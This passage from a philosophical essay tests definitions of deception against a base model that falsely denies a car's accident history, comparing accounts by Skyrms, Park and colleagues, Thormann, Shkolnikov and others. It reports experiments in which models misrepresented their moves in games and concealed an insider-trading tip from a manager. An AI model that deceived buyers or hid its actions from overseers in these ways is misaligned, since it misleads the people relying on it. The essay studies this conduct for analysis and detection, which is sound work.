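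The definition also requires only that the truth was available, not that the model used it. A network that overlooked the repair record would therefore count as deceiving the buyer, as long as the document supplied a goal, whereas we would call a human seller who skimmed the file and missed the record careless.

Taylor and Bergen's experiments suggest how to test for more than carelessness. They had 18 models play simple games in which a model chose a move and could send the other player a false message about it. In one condition the other player had already moved, so the message couldn't affect the outcome. Every model misrepresented its move in some conditions, and generally did so more often when it could help them. These models had been through post-training, but someone could try the same comparison on a base model by having the buyer ask about accidents only after an irreversible sale.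 If the model then denied accidents much less often, its denials would at least depend on whether a lie could still achieve anything.

### When false signals become normal

Skyrms's definition requires misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense, so it raises the same question about what the model gains. A further difficulty is that whether a message misinforms depends on what receivers already expect.

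*Photinus* males might adapt to their predators. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online forum post, points out that if mates and predators send the same flash, an adapted male no longer takes it as favouring one over the other. By the formal measure, the flash no longer misinforms him, although the predator still uses it to catch males. Similarly, if buyers learned that inboxes deny accidents whatever the car's history, "No, never" would leave a buyer's confidence in an accident at 0.4, so it would carry log₂(0.4/0.4) = 0 bits of information. To keep the definition tidy, according to the post, some authors accept that such signals are no longer deceptive.

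Skyrms's definition may also include too much. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez analyses senders and receivers as joint managers of a communication channel, each with their own measure of how badly a message distorts things. Some of the arrangements that are deceptive on Skyrms's definition are cooperative, and neither party exploits the other.

McWhirter's definition, from *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), compares a signal's use with typical use in the population. Suppose 10 in every 100 human sellers of damaged cars deny the damage, while the model denies it 70 times in 100. The model's use of "No, never" is then highly unusual compared with human sellers, but normal compared with other copies of the model, since they all deny damage at the same rate.

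The choice of population therefore matters, and it matters more as such systems spread. If copies of the model answered 900 of every 1,000 questions about damaged cars and people answered the rest, the average rate of denial would be 64 per cent. The model's 70 per cent would be close to normal, and the human sellers' 10 per cent would be the oddity. It would be strange if the replies stopped being deceptive because more sellers had bought the software. (If the definition also requires the sender to gain from the unusual use, the earlier problem about benefit returns.)

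Mistakes can be unusual too. A dealer who unknowingly buys mostly repaired wrecks will deny accidents on damaged cars far more often than other sellers, and will profit from it. To exclude him, the comparison has to include what each seller knew, which is harder to specify for a language model.

### Regular false beliefs

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition most favourable to the objector. It defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, such as winning games, pleasing users or imitating text. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, and Park and colleagues say their interest is more behavioural than philosophical.

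Park and colleagues explicitly include base models in their definition by naming imitation. A language model that answers questions with the aim of continuing text plausibly is pursuing something other than the truth, so they call it deceptive when the model regularly repeats common misconceptions. They acknowledge that some readers will disagree, for example because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs.

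However, the words "as a means" fit this case badly. A poker program's bluff works only if the other players believe it, so their false belief is a means to winning. A base model imitates a dishonest seller equally well whether or not the buyer believes the reply, so her false belief is not a means to the imitation. The definition therefore excludes the car-sale reply if we take "as a means" seriously. Ignoring those words would include the reply, but would also include honest people who regularly repeat a superstition because everyone around them does.

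Requiring a regular pattern excludes an isolated mistake, such as one capuchin's false alarm, but not regular mistakes. Park and colleagues have a reason to tolerate this, since they want to identify risks, and a machine that misleads people every day needs attention whatever the explanation. A definition that fails the Error Condition may be adequate for that purpose.

Other behavioural definitions have similar trouble. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, considers Christian Tarsney's, which counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Both the model's reply and the honest seller's are deceptive by this definition. Another, by Leonard Dung, treats an entity as capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs by behaviour that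 occurs because those beliefs further its goals. Dung counts something as having a goal if saying so helps to predict what it does.

Thormann tests both Tarsney's and Dung's definitions with a story about Mary, whose phone shows the wrong day. John laughs at her for thinking it is Tuesday, and she shows him the phone to make him stop. He then believes it is Tuesday too. His false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, and she acted to produce it, but she was only mistaken. Thormann adds that neither Tarsney nor Dung meant to define deception completely. Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and Dung was defining a minimal capacity for deception. Dung also agrees that when a system has beliefs, those beliefs matter more than whether the false belief it produces serves its goals.

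### Functions without selection

Someone who objects to defining functions by selection history could keep Artiga and Paternotte's idea that deception has the function of misleading, but take functions in Cummins's sense, as contributions to a capacity of some larger system. The seller, the script, the model and the buyer form a system that can sell damaged cars at full price. The denial contributes to that capacity by misleading the buyer, so misleading is its function in Cummins's sense.

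The honest seller's denial contributes to the same capacity in the same way. If the analyst chooses another capacity, such as the network's ability to continue documents, the buyer's belief plays no part. On this account, whether the reply deceives seems to depend on which capacity the analyst wants to explain. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* raises the related problem that functions of Cummins's sort set no standard for how a part should work. A part that stops making its usual contribution has a different causal role but hasn't malfunctioned.

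Forward-looking theories define a trait's function by its future or possible benefits. In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a trait has a function if it gives its bearer a tendency to survive or reproduce in its natural habitat, whether or not selection has acted on it yet. In Bence Nanay's version, the function depends on what the trait would do for its bearer in possible situations close to the actual one. On both theories, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping because pumping will keep him alive.

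To apply this idea to software, we need something like survival, such as subscription renewal. Suppose a company offers two versions of an inbox program, each to 1,000 people selling damaged cars. The version that denies accidents sells 600 cars, and the version that admits them sells 400. Customers renew their subscription 90 per cent of the time if the car sold and 50 per cent of the time if it didn't. The first version gets 540 + 200 = 740 renewals, and the second gets 360 + 300 = 660. The false denials therefore help the first version to last even before anyone has renewed, so on a forward-looking theory, misleading buyers could already be their function.

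If a court then ordered sellers to refund everyone who had received a false denial, the advantage would disappear, and so would the function, even though nothing about the model or any past sale had changed. The theory also covers some honest mistakes. If people who never check a car's history sell more cars and stay in business longer because their ignorance misleads buyers, their honest denials may acquire the function of misleading.

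*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes "deployment functions", which come from people's purposes. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design it, deploy it or use it to do that. A part of the system then gets its function from what it contributes to this, even if nobody knows the part exists. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that stop cracks. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so forming the plates was the minerals' function.

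The proposal concerns what the internal states of networks represent, but it can be extended to deception. Suppose a fraudster connects a base model to an inbox to pass off damaged cars as sound. The purpose of the whole system is then to mislead buyers. Some part of the network contributes to the fraud by making the reply "No" probable when the file contains a repair record. That part therefore has the function of producing false denials, even though the fraudster doesn't know it exists, and the reply that reaches the buyer has the function of misleading her.

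A researcher gives the same document to the same network to find out how often it denies accidents. In this use, the system's function is to measure the model's habits, and the reply "No, never" is data. If a visitor reads it on the screen and concludes that the car is sound, the reply has misled him unintentionally. The same words from the same weights are deceptive in the fraudster's use but not in the researcher's, because only the fraudster runs the model to mislead someone.

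In the original car sale, the owner wanted accurate answers, so the false denial is a malfunction. That verdict is plausible, but it doesn't help the objector, who wanted the reply to be deceptive even though nobody intended it. Artiga and Paternotte could accept most of the proposal, since they already let intentions confer functions. The proposal also doesn't say which purpose prevails when people have different ones. The developers designed the fraudster's model to predict text, the fraudster deploys it to mislead, and the buyer uses it to learn about the car. Since nobody designs or deploys a firefly, deployment functions also can't be the basis of a general account of deception.

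### Beliefs and desires in a thinner sense

Another approach considers the deceiver's internal states. Thormann defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", generalised versions of belief and desire that a machine could have without a mind. Together, these states function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one while the other stays the same leads to different behaviour. A thermostat only just qualifies, because its temperature reading and target setting can vary independently and together determine whether the heating comes on.

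An entity strategically deceives someone, on Thormann's definition, if and only if:

1. its behaviour causes the other party to g-believe something false, or keeps them from g-believing the truth,
2. it g-believes the truth itself, and
3. its behaviour results, in the way that g-attitudes function to cause behaviour, from its g-desire that the other party have the false g-belief and its g-belief that this behaviour will bring that about.

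The definition handles error well. It excludes Mary and the honest seller because neither g-believes the truth. It also excludes a model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, g-believes it, and convinces a user with a link to one of those forums.

For the car-sale reply, condition (1) holds and condition (2) is plausible, given the evidence that base models encode whether simple statements are true. Condition (3) is harder to meet. Thormann uses "function" in the etiological sense, so a state counts as a g-desire only if its role explains why it exists, through training, learning or a designer's intentions. If a state representing the seller's wish to be believed survived pretraining, it did so because it helped predict sellers' words, so it is doubtful that its function is to make anyone believe the seller. Thormann may be more optimistic about this condition,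 and mentions training on human-written text as a process that includes agents like those a model will later talk to.

So this definition still depends on history, since a network assembled by chance would have no g-attitudes and could not deceive anyone. Thormann mentions an alternative on which a system has whatever g-attitudes best explain its behaviour or internal computations. That version would treat the twins alike, but applying it would require showing that g-desires explain the reply better than role-play does.

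Thormann's definition is also stricter than Artiga and Paternotte's account. It excludes conditioned reflexes, such as an opossum's habit of feigning death, and flattery that a chatbot produces only because contradicting users led to poor ratings. By this standard, even the twin rewarded for fooling buyers may not deceive strategically, since its "No, never" may be a fixed response to questions about accidents, not one adjusted to what this buyer is likely to believe. The definition also excludes the firefly's flash if the flash is equally inflexible. That matters little for Thormann, who is defining strategic deception by AI, but it would be a problem for anyone who wants a single account of deception.

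The definition suggests what to look for in a network. Thormann proposes training a probe on the network's activity to detect when another agent acquires a false belief, checking whether the same activity appears at the last token of a deceptive answer, and then disrupting it. If the model then became worse at producing deceptive answers, its representation of the listener's belief would be helping to cause them. Nobody has yet shown this, but Thormann cites work in which researchers got models that had been told to lie to answer honestly, by replacing the activity behind the lie with activity from an honest answer.

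### Whether the misleading effect explains the choice

Suppose a machine tosses two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and keep quiet about it. Shkolnikov (2026) uses this machine in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* to show that an output can look like deceit even though nothing selected it for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov defines deceit as a system misstating what it knows, intending this to mislead the recipient, while pursuing some goal, which other people may have given it. The paper also identifies four ways researchers infer too much from what a model writes.

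**Deferred commitment** is the mistake of treating a model's later report as evidence of an earlier decision. Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had produced the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and no particular choice could exist. When asked later, the models gave answers spread over the ten options. When the text specified the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9 per cent probability. So if the buyer later asks the inbox why it lied and the model continues with "I was afraid you'd walk away", that answer is new text and isn't evidence of a motive behind the denial.

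**Selection misattribution** is the mistake of taking an output for the model's preference when random sampling picked it. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The models could give a false answer even when they ranked the true one higher. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. In the car sale, a denial with a probability of 0.2 would be an unlucky draw, but the buyer never sees the probabilities and so couldn't tell.

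A model may genuinely prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, and overlooking this is **utility misattribution**. A model that says damaged cars had no accidents and invents accidents for sound ones is just unreliable. To test whether the preference depends on misleading the recipient, Shkolnikov varied what the recipient knew. In a simulated trading firm, each of two models had traded on a tip and had to report to a manager, who in one version already knew about the tip. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for one model and 13 for the other. The difference depended heavily on framing, at 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

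Shkolnikov calls the last mistake **emergence misattribution**. Someone who reads out a misleading script can deceive a listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Likewise, a model's strategy may come from its prompt or its training text. When the prompt gave the trading models a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, also spelling out the tactic raised their preference for concealment by about 48 points for one model and 24 for the other. Shkolnikov concludes that the source of any strategy the prompt doesn't supply remains unknown, because it could have come from pretraining.

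An experimenter could easily adapt the test of the recipient's knowledge by adding a line to the car-sale document saying that the buyer already has the workshop's record. If the probability of a denial fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the model would be responding to whether the denial could mislead her. This would be much better evidence for the objector than the false denial alone. But human liars also stop denying what the other person plainly knows, so a network that only predicted liars would show the same fall. Shkolnikov's definition doesn't require the model to have invented the strategy, but it does require an intent to mislead, and a model could predict that intent in a person without having it.

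Shkolnikov's test closely parallels the history-based account. Artiga and Paternotte ask whether misleading people in the past explains why an output exists, while Shkolnikov asks whether the expected misleading effect explains why the model favours it now. Errors fail both tests because their misleading effects don't explain them. The false denial in the car sale hasn't passed either test. Shkolnikov's test suits the objector better because a base model could pass it without any history of fooling readers, and the twins would get the same result.

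### The verdicts compared

The table is based on three assumptions: the firefly's flash is a fixed response, the mistaken alarm is a single call by a capuchin that gains nothing from it, and the sudden mutation case is set on the first morning that some monkeys call "leopard" to get fruit. An automatic script trained the rewarded twin, so nobody wanted it to lie. The entry for "systematic false beliefs" follows how Park and colleagues apply their definition to imitation. No definition that clearly includes the car-sale reply reliably excludes mistakes.

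| Definition by | Firefly | Mistaken alarm | Sudden mutation | Car-sale reply | Rewarded twin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past selection for misleading | Yes | No | No | No, unless it inherits the function of human lies | Yes | Identical networks can get different verdicts |
| Benefit to the sender, measured for AI by the training objective | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Profitable mistakes count, and the measure for AI depends on training history |
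| Unusual use of a signal | Yes, compared with honest females | No | Yes | Yes compared with people, no compared with other copies | Same as the car-sale reply | A false signal stops being deceptive when it becomes common |
| Systematic false beliefs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regular mistakes count |
| Causal role | Yes | Depends on the capacity chosen | Yes | Yes, as part of a system for selling cars | Yes, as part of the same system | The analyst's interests can settle the verdict |
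| Future or possible benefit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if sellers keep whatever sells | Same as the car-sale reply | Changed prospects can alter the verdict on the same behaviour |
| Deployment purpose | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No | No | It can't cover animals |
| Generalised beliefs and desires | No | No | No | Doubtful | Unclear | It excludes reflexes and still relies on history |
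| Intent, with the misleading effect explaining the choice | No | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | It excludes simple animals, and copied strategies are hard to tell from intent |
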